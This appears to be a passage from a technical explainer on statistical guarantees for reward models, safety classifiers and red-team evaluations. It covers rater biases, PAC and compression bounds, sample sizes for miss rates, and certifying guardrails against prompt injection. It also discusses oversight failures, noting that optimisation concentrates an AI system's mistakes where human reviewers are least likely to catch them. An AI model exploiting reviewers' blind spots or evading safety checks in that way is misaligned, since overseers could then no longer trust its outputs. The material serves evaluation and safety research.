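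All this assumes that the formula correctly describes how people choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption and start from the recorded comparisons. They prove that some reward exactly reproduces the choice probabilities if and only if the odds of choosing A over B equal a ratio h(x, A)/h(x, B), where h assigns a positive number to each answer to the prompt x. The odds must then multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1.

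One way to meet the condition is to draw the preferred and rejected answers independently for each prompt. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of being drawn as the preferred answer to its probability of being drawn as the rejected one. The two answers are not independent in datasets where someone edits a bad answer into a good one, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may not fit such data.

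### When no reward fits the choices

Pukdee and colleagues show that even if no reward fits, training with unlimited data converges to the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. "Closest" means having the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

That weighting matters when preferences are intransitive. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 2 to 1. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the three answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that people will choose A over C 80% of the time, when only 33% would. Testing the model on the same two pairs would not reveal this error.

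In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. When the choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. Although the learned reward approached the same best-fitting reward in both cases, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when the choices did not follow the formula, and more data would not remove the remaining error.

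Their analysis also identifies two quantities that govern how much data it takes to order answers correctly when a true reward does exist. One is the margin, which is the difference in true reward between two answers. Small estimation errors don't reverse the order when the margin is large. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs determine the reward differences that matter in the test. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82% accuracy. Training on two datasets that emphasise safety, which had much lower connectivity to the test, gave 74% and 75%. The correct answers in this test came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so these accuracies measure agreement with that model.

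Pooling choices from people who disagree causes another kind of misfit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and no restriction on the reward function.

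The Borda count does not measure how much is at stake for each person. For example, suppose a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The learned reward then scores those answers higher, however much the poorer students lose.

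A reward model's ranking can also contradict the majority's. Suppose three of five annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A. Without C in the data, it would score A above B. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to shift the result. They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer, which at least makes disagreement visible.

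The formula can fit human choices even when they are systematically wrong, as with the labellers' preference for confident answers mentioned earlier. If labellers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time, the formula fits their choices exactly by scoring the wrong answer 0.85 higher.

### Is a guarantee about annotators worth having?

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" (point 20). A system that learns their feedback faithfully therefore learns a wrong description of what people want, and Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly maximising such feedback would kill the raters. If he is right, a smaller ε measured against human ratings is not reassuring, because it means the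 model has copied the raters' errors more exactly. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses this argument.

Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels, but only while the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Under that condition, a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. This tolerance doesn't help in a blind spot, because the most common label there is wrong.

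A better reply is to ask people only what they can judge reliably. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes "scalable oversight" as methods that reduce hard questions to easier ones, for example by letting two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving models the human as an oracle H that returns a random answer to each question, and considers a procedure M that may consult H. He wants to prove that M(H) is safe. M can overcome noise in H by asking enough times, but Irving requires the claim to hold even when H makes systematic errors.

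People's errors may be hard to avoid even then. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in such protocols. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the reviewers' average error rate on ordinary work would understate how often they miss the system's mistakes.

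The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how wrong the labels are. A model's error against the intended target is at most its error against the labels plus the labels' own error against that target. A PAC guarantee bounds the first term, which is useful because better labels help little if nobody knows whether the model matches them. Yudkowsky's objection concerns the second term, which can be small when somebody can check a judgement against the facts, for instance by running a program. Where people differ about values, the second term may not be defined, and then the most anyone can establish is agreement with a named group under a named policy.

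Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked Irving how to choose ε, the assumed rate of human error. Collecting more human judgements cannot determine ε, for the same reason that it cannot reveal a blind spot. A developer can measure ε on questions whose answers are known by other means, but must then assume that people are as accurate on questions whose answers are not.

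## Can a bound be derived from the training data alone?

A developer can bound a model's true error from its training data alone by adding a penalty to its training error. The penalty depends on how many models the training procedure could have returned, or on how many bits it takes to describe the one it returned. For an ordinary large network, the penalty is far above 100%. Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds for large language models by compressing what the models learn, but a bound from testing on a modest number of held-out examples is usually much tighter.

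### Training error plus a penalty

Such a bound is attractive mainly because labels are expensive, and it lets a developer use every labeled example both to train the model and to compute the bound. The safety test set in the first section has only 249 harmful pairs, so holding out a fifth of them for testing would leave about 50 fewer for training.

Training error tends to underestimate error on new examples, because training picks a model that does well on the training examples. The counting argument in the first section corrected for this with the term ln|H|, which is infinite for an infinite class. But many infinite classes are simple in the sense that they can label a given set of examples in relatively few ways. For example, a classifier that flags any text scoring above a threshold has infinitely many possible thresholds, but they produce only 101 different labellings of 100 texts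 with different scores, because all thresholds between two neighbouring scores flag the same texts.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends this idea to other classes. It is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. The threshold rule has VC dimension 1, because no threshold flags the lower-scoring of two texts without also flagging the higher. A class with VC dimension d can label m ≥ d inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways. The logarithm of such a count can replace ln|H| in the bound, with somewhat worse constants.

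Bounds of this type hold for every model in the class at once. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives one for reward models, and another that applies when the distribution of answers shifts. But for large networks the classical bounds are usually vacuous, meaning that they allow an error of 100% or more. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, attribute this largely to the very large number of parameters. A class that can fit any labelling of the training sample will also fit the actual labels, so low training error alone is not evidence of low error on new data.

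### Counting bits instead of models

Compression bounds give each model its own penalty. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a prior P, which assigns every hypothesis h a positive number so that the total is at most 1. The developer then divides the permitted failure probability δ among the hypotheses and gives each one the share δP(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of h exceeds its measured error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples. Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives

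true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all hypotheses at once. If P is uniform over a finite class H, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|.

A file format can supply the prior. Suppose the developer fixes a code that turns each model into a string of bits, and no model's string is the beginning of another's. If L(h) is the length of the string for h, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as P. The penalty becomes

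√((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula. The table applies the formula to a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons, with δ = 0.05 and error measured as the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

| What the code has to describe | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A model update that fits in 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 0.059 |
| 8,192 weights at 2 bits each | 16,384 | 0.24 |
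| 8,192 weights at 16 bits each | 131,072 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion parameters at 1 bit each | 8 billion | about 170 |
| 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each | 128 billion | about 670 |

For the update in the first row, the bound is the training error plus 5.9 percentage points. For the last row, the bound is about 67,000%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Getting the added term down to 5.9 points in that case would take about 13 trillion comparisons.

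The rows with 8,192 weights could describe a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. The language model adds no bits if the developer chose it independently of the comparisons, because it can then be part of the decoder. A penalty above 0.5 makes the bound useless here, since a coin flip orders half of all pairs correctly, so the description can be at most about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes.

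### Why the prior has to come first

The developer must choose the code before drawing the sample, because the derivation assigns each hypothesis its share of δ in advance. Otherwise, the developer could give the trained model the one-bit string "0", and the penalty would be only 0.4 points however badly the model had overfitted. Any prior fixed in advance is valid, though a poor one makes the bound loose.

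PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s, extend the idea to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution Q that training produces. A common form is

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2n))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the KL term equals ln(1/P(h)), and the bound reduces to the compression bound apart from a small logarithmic term. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, Q can spread over all of them, which makes the penalty lower than for a single exact setting. Practitioners call Q the "posterior", but as Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, it need not come from P by Bayes' theorem.

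Tasdighi and colleagues use a sharper version, in which the penalty shrinks as the training error approaches zero. For a 1,000-bit model and 100,000 comparisons, the penalty is about 3.9 percentage points at a training error of 10%, and 0.7 at a training error of zero. This happens for the same reason that learning needed fewer examples in the first section when a perfect hypothesis existed.

The prior may also depend on data, as long as the bound is computed on separate examples. A developer can use one part of the sample to find a good prior and the rest to compute the bound, which makes KL smaller but leaves fewer examples to measure the error. Tasdighi and colleagues repeat this split several times to certify policies for simulated locomotion, and their bounds become tighter with more rounds. In the extreme case, the developer trains the model on the first part and puts all of the prior's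 probability on that trained model. KL is then zero, and the bound amounts to an ordinary held-out test on the second part.

### A hate-speech classifier in 25 bits

Madras and colleagues computed a PAC-Bayes bound for something close to a safety classifier. They left the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged and searched for a prompt that would make it recognise hate speech in a public dataset of online comments. Only the prompt depends on the data, so only it needs a prior. As the prior, they used the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt after a short introduction to the task.

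Madras and colleagues' best bound was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which has a probability of about 1 in 37 million under this prior (25 bits). The prompt's training error was 13.1%, its test error was 11.2%, and the bound on its true error was 46.8% at 90% confidence. That is only slightly below the 50% error of random guessing, and they acknowledge that it isn't low enough to be useful, but they had only 150 to 300 examples. They report that Akinwande and colleagues, with far more data, had earlier obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for image-classification prompts.

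A search that optimized only for accuracy produced a long prompt that listed race, religion, ethnicity and intent to cause harm. It had a lower training error, 8.7%, but took 120 bits, and its bound was 163% (or 95% after adjusting for the smaller number of comments the search had tried it on). Its test error was 14.1%, higher than the short prompt's. One would expect this if the penalty tracks overfitting, although the confidence intervals of the test errors overlap.

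### Bounds for a model with four billion parameters

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts tasks and a program checks the answers, for instance by running unit tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on its tasks when trained this way. The training uses a fixed program instead of a learned reward model, but their method of deriving bounds could also apply to a small update that turns a language model into a reward model.

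Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and learns small additional matrices. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher on answers the student had written. Training the student changed only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 numbers in total. Fixed random matrices turn these numbers into weight changes, and the decoder can regenerate the matrices from a known seed. The researchers then rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values and compressed the result to less than a kilobyte.

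The teacher's size doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the final student. To handle the randomness of the student's answers, Zhu and colleagues rewrite the sampling of words as a fixed function of the problem, the model and random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the model. They then average over 64 answers per problem.

The last column of the table applies their formula with δ = 0.05. Each value in it includes about 2.2 points because they measured accuracy on 4,096 problems instead of the full dataset.

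| Task | Problems | Bits | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the reported result that the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. In a separate calculation based on the three-level reward used for SQL training, the guaranteed accuracy is 56%, compared with 64% measured and 4% for the original model. Because of the compression, the students keep only 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Standard LoRA on the same model gives vacuous bounds.

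An update of 7,726 bits has about one bit for every 59 mathematics problems, so it can't have memorised their answers. The original model might have, because the datasets include public collections, such as MMLU and NuminaMath, that are older than Qwen3.5-4B, and its developers may have trained it on some of them. If they did, the original model, and therefore the prior, would not be independent of the sample.

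### A theorem for a reward model, without a number

*VRM* contains a PAC-Bayes theorem for its new kind of reward model but never computes the bound. It reports only benchmark results, such as 92.4% accuracy on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model.

For each comparison, the model infers hidden variables: the weights of objectives such as safety and helpfulness, and a set of features for each answer. It computes the two scores from these variables alone. The penalty in the theorem is

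√((D + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln N + 8) / (2N − 1))

where N is the number of comparisons, and D adds up, over all of them, how far the inferred distributions are from fixed priors. Because D has a contribution from every comparison, more data need not make the penalty smaller. An average divergence of 2 per comparison already gives a penalty of about 1.

This bound can never fall below 50%, the error of a coin flip. The features of both answers have the same prior, so if the model drew them from that prior, it would order a pair correctly at most half the time. Pinsker's inequality implies that for the training error e to be below ½, the inferred distributions must differ from the priors by an average of at least 2(½ − e)² per comparison. The formula then gives a penalty of at least ½ − e, and adding the training error e makes the bound at least ½.

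The paper's bound never guarantees better accuracy than coin flipping, so even if it is tighter than the bound for a traditional reward model, as the paper argues, it can't explain why the model does well on benchmarks. The penalty also omits the network's weights, even though training fits them to the same comparisons. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) uses the standard theorem, with the prior and posterior over the reward model's parameters. The KL term then appears once for the whole model instead of once per comparison, so for a given KL the penalty does shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

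### How a held-out test compares

A bound from a held-out test has no term for the model's description length, because the model is already fixed when somebody draws the test examples. Suppose the developer keeps 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points to the measured error, however many parameters the model has. To get the same margin from a compression bound on all 100,000 comparisons, the developer would have to describe the model in 39 bits.

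The published bounds are also much looser than bounds from fresh data. If the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had an error of 11.2% on 160 fresh comments, the upper limit at 90% confidence would be about 20%, less than half of the 46.8% from the PAC-Bayes bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that their compression penalty vanishes on an independent sample. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, their formula gives a margin of 2.4 points instead of 6 to 11. They had plenty of fresh problems, since each training stage used at most 12,800 (200 steps of 64 problems) and training never used most of the mathematics problems.

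One practical advantage of a bound from the training data is that, like the agnostic bound in the first section, it still holds after the developer has compared thousands of candidates and kept the best. If the developer uses a held-out set to choose among candidates, the set is no longer independent of the chosen candidate, and a bound computed from it is valid only if the calculation accounts for that choice.

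### What the bounds can explain

A held-out test measures how well a model generalises but doesn't show why. A model may generalise because it has a short description, and Qiu and colleagues looked for such descriptions of language models trained from scratch, where there is no pre-trained network to exclude from the description's length. The previous best bounds were based on rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which gives a description that grows in proportion to the network's size even if the network has learned almost nothing.

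They encode the training process instead. A "student" network, initially untrained, generates candidate texts from a known random seed. A "teacher" network trained on real data selects one of them, so that the selected texts follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on the selected text, and the process repeats. Anyone with the initial network, the seed and the list of selections can rebuild the final student, so only the selections take up space. Each selection needs roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when the two nearly agree.

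By this measure, larger networks need fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, although they have up to a hundred times as many parameters. When Qiu and colleagues increased data and parameters together, at 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, the bits per parameter fell and the bound became tighter. This would help explain why very large networks do well on new text when we would expect them to overfit based on their number of parameters. The result applies directly only to the student, so a developer with an existing model would first have to train a student to imitate it.

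Qiu and colleagues also applied this code to a network trained several times on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalty rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass. They interpret this as gradual memorisation. However, part of the rise comes from the method, because the code gets longer with every training step and never gets shorter when the network forgets something.

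## How much can a held-out sample prove about a safety classifier?

If a safety classifier catches every one of about 3,000 harmful examples drawn independently, its developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests from the same distribution. Showing a much lower miss rate takes more harmful examples than most developers can find. The guarantee doesn't hold if the examples influenced how the developer built or chose the classifier.

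### Estimating a proportion

Suppose a developer stops changing a classifier and then draws n new examples from D. If the examples are independent, the classifier gets each one wrong with the same probability p, and the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. This holds whatever the network's size. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) describes the test as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier draws the examples. Independence is the only assumption in this setting that nobody can verify.

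The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, turns the number of mistakes into an upper limit on p. After k mistakes in n examples, the limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

The left side is the probability of k or fewer mistakes, and it falls as p rises. If the true error is above the limit, the sample had unusually few mistakes, which happens with probability at most δ. The probability of k or more mistakes gives a lower limit in the same way, and a two-sided interval uses δ/2 for each limit.

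Langford's example is a weather classifier that is wrong on 38 of 100 days. The exact 90% interval for its error is 30% to 47%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 26% to 50%. The relative difference is much larger when the observed error is near zero. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 2.2% at 95% confidence, and the exact calculation gives 0.1%. Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations. If a classifier makes no mistakes, that interval includes only zero error, even when the test has just five examples.

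### No misses in 3,000 examples

When there are no mistakes, only one term of the sum remains. For 95% confidence, the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had never had, if they had treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate just under 1%.

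For a safety classifier, n is the number of harmful examples in the test and p is the miss rate.

| Harmful examples, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Misses this allows per million harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 249 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The second row is the number of harmful pairs in the test set from the first section. A classifier that caught them all could still miss one harmful request in 84.

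If the classifier misses any examples, the developer needs a larger sample to support a limit of 0.1%: about 4,740 examples with one miss and about 6,300 with two. But the developer has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is exactly 0.1%. It has a 5% chance of getting through a fixed sample of 3,000 without a miss. If the developer responds to a single miss by extending the test to 4,740 examples, the classifier's chance of passing rises to about 7.6%.

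### Finding the harmful examples

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample has to contain 30 million requests to include about 3,000 harmful ones. Labelling all 30 million at 30 seconds each would take 250,000 hours. Even when a group makes up 2% of the population, *ProxyGuard* (2026) estimates that an audit would have to screen about 25,000 records to find 500 from that group.

Reviewers can find harmful requests faster by looking where they expect them, for instance among the requests that the classifier flags, but the harmful requests it misses are all among the unflagged ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, the classifier flags 1,000, and reviewers find that 95 of these are harmful. They also check 3,000 random unflagged requests and find none harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of the 999,000 unflagged requests could be harmful, or about 1,000 requests. The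 classifier might therefore have missed as many as 91% of all harmful requests. To lower this limit to 10%, reviewers would have to check roughly a quarter of a million random unflagged requests without finding a harmful one.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes this difficulty in practice. The researchers wanted to estimate the share of rule violations that an automated scanner catches in transcripts of AI agents at work. They sampled both flagged and unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, but still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates had wide confidence intervals.

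Choosing more carefully which items to review would help. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that reviewers would ideally sample only the items the classifier gets wrong, but this would require knowing the labels beforehand. A second classifier that makes different mistakes could roughly guide the choice, as long as reviewers also sample the requests that neither classifier flags.

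Developers can also write harmful examples themselves or hire people to attack the system. It's easy to collect 3,000 that way. The limit then applies to requests from the same writers working in the same way, and real users may write different ones.

### Separate samples for misses and false alarms

As the first section showed, a classifier can have a low error rate on mixed traffic and still have a high miss rate. The miss rate depends only on harmful examples and the false-alarm rate only on harmless ones, so a developer can collect the two samples separately and choose the size of each. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) do this for guardrails that consist of a general-purpose language model and written instructions. They set a limit on the miss rate, then look for the instructions that let through as many harmless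 requests as possible.

Estimating the false-positive rate takes its own large sample because, when the condition being detected is rare, even a tiny rate can produce far more false alarms than hits. *The First Positive* (2022) shows this with a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. The test had produced no false positives in 13,000 people. If its true false-positive rate were one in 13,000, only 4.9% of people with a positive result would have the condition. Under the 3/n rule, the rate could be three times as high, which would reduce this share to 1.7%. Reducing the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% lowers the 4.9% only to 4.5%.

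If 100 of every million requests to a service are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms per million requests, so at least ten of every eleven flags are wrong. A rate of 0.001% produces about ten false alarms per million. To support that lower rate, the developer needs about 300,000 harmless requests with no false alarm. Almost any random sample of traffic will do, and people have to check only the requests the classifier flags, since an unflagged request can't be a false alarm.

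### Near-duplicates and leaked examples

Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful requests and makes 30 paraphrases of each. If the classifier treats all the paraphrases of a request alike, the 3,000 prompts amount to only 100 independent tests. Catching them all then supports an upper limit of 3% on the miss rate, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would support. Real test sets contain many near-copies. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, are near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95.

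Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, borrows a correction from survey sampling. If prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur warns that using this effective size in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

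Failure rates can also be confusing when it's unclear whether they count prompts or responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 harmful prompts produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. The card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

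Duplicates between the test set and the training set are worse, because the classifier may have memorised the answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models from seven organisations and found that performance dropped by 57.2% on new prompts. The paper suggests that public benchmarks may have leaked into the training data, although the new prompts might simply have been harder.

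### Choosing the best of many classifiers

A developer rarely tests just one classifier. Suppose 1,000 versions all have a true miss rate of 0.2%, and the developer tests each on the same 3,000 harmful examples. Each version has only a 0.25% chance of catching them all, but if the versions make mistakes independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. The developer would deploy that version with a claimed upper limit of 0.1% on its miss rate, which is half the true rate.

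The union bound repairs this, as it did for a finite class in the first section. For N versions, the developer computes each limit with δ/N in place of δ. With no misses, the limit becomes approximately

ln(N/δ) / n

For 1,000 versions and δ = 0.05, a limit of 0.1% takes about 9,900 harmful examples instead of 3,000. For a million versions, it takes about 16,800. The correction is valid even if the versions make the same mistakes, though it then requires more data than necessary. Choosing a version on one set and testing only that version on a fresh set of 3,000 often takes fewer examples. But if that version fails, the developer has no certified version.

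Jawad and colleagues use the union bound to choose a guardrail's instructions. They generate N sets of instructions from training data, compute a Clopper–Pearson limit for each at level δ/N, and discard any whose limit is above the target miss rate. They then choose the remaining set that lets the most harmless requests through. If no set remains, the procedure returns nothing. The selected guardrails did not exceed the target miss rate on new examples in tests on four datasets, which covered attacks such as prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take over a model).

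### Using the same test set again

The union bound needs a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the test set. A developer who examines the misses, fixes them and runs the test again has no such list, because each new version depends on the test examples. After enough rounds the classifier will pass, perhaps because it has learned those particular examples.

One solution is for an independent tester to report only "pass" or "fail", and for the developer to stop at the first pass. Each new version can then depend on the test set only through the fact that all earlier versions failed. The developer could in principle have listed the whole sequence in advance, so the union bound applies with N equal to the maximum number of attempts. Allowing up to twenty attempts requires about 6,000 harmful examples for a limit of 0.1%.

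Jawad and colleagues also test a more flexible method, called Guess-and-Check. It first computes a limit on the miss rate from the training data, and rejects the candidate without using the test set if this limit is too high. Otherwise it checks the limit against the test set. If the training data gave the more cautious limit, the method releases that limit, which reveals only that the check succeeded. If not, it releases a rounded version of the test result and counts a failure. The search stops after a fixed number of failures. Each new set of instructions can therefore be based on earlier results without invalidating the final limit.

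### What red-team tests can prove

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a language model produce harmful answers. Counting those answers poses the same statistical problem as counting a classifier's misses. Kaur lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from such a test: the sample must be large enough, the test prompts must represent those in deployment, and success must carry over to other wordings and new kinds of attack. The calculations below concern only sample size.

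If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. In the last column of the table, a clean result must instead multiply the odds in favour of a harm rate of p/2, as against p, by ten.

| True harm rate | Chance of no harmful answer in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to get this chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a tenfold change in the odds |
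|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. Someone who initially thought rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should then give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Even if the alternative were a model that never gives a harmful answer, the probability of the 0.1% rate would fall only to 37%, so the weak result isn't due to the similarity of the two rates.

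Showing that one model is safer than another is harder still. Kaur calculates the power of eight test suites, the chance that each would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench has a power of 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has 18.7%. The largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, reaches 59.3%. Reaching 80%, the usual target in medical trials, would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them, and not all eight suites measure harm (one counts unnecessary refusals and another is a multiple-choice quiz), so the figures reflect the suites' sample sizes, not their quality.

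For very rare harms, Kaur proves that a clean result on a fixed set of prompts is almost no evidence of safety at any practical sample size. A clean result on at most 100,000 independent prompts can't double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis if the harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

Failed attacks by skilled attackers may provide some evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 2,200 prompts with no harmful answers, if unsafe models answer 0.1% of them harmfully and safe models never do. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure multiplies the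 odds by only 1.5. These success rates are illustrative, and estimating real ones would require models known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, because the attacker chooses each prompt in response to the last answer.

### Bounds for a single prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses each token at random from a probability distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and bounds the probability p of a harmful answer. The obvious method is to sample answers, have an "oracle" label each as harmful or harmless, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for p.

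If none of the sampled answers is harmful, the lower end of that interval is zero, because a model that never gives a harmful answer would produce the same result. The lower end can be positive only if at least one sampled answer is harmful, and if p is one in a million, finding one takes about a million samples on average.

Nazeri and colleagues avoid this by using the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once a search has found some harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on p, because any that the search missed can only add to the total. The search doesn't have to be random or thorough, and the bound holds with certainty instead of with 95% confidence.

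In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling found no harmful answers and gave intervals from zero to between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending on the settings. Those upper limits correspond to samples of about 70 to 95 answers. The best exact lower bound was about 6 in 10 million, so the probability of a harmful answer is above zero, but the upper limit is about 80,000 times the lower one. A larger search can raise the lower bound, but only more sampling can reduce the upper limit, which a developer needs to show that harm is rare.

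The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, as Jawad and colleagues point out. An outside tester could still sample answers from such a service and compute an upper limit.

Both bounds depend on the oracle. In the explosives experiment, the oracle labeled an answer harmful if it contained any name from a list of three chemicals, one of which was acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The true probability of harm can be below the "certain" lower bound if the oracle labels harmless answers as harmful, and above the upper bound if it misses harmful ones. The lower bound also assumes that an answer which has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. This is always true with a word list, but a learned safety classifier might label the answer harmless once the next sentence is added.

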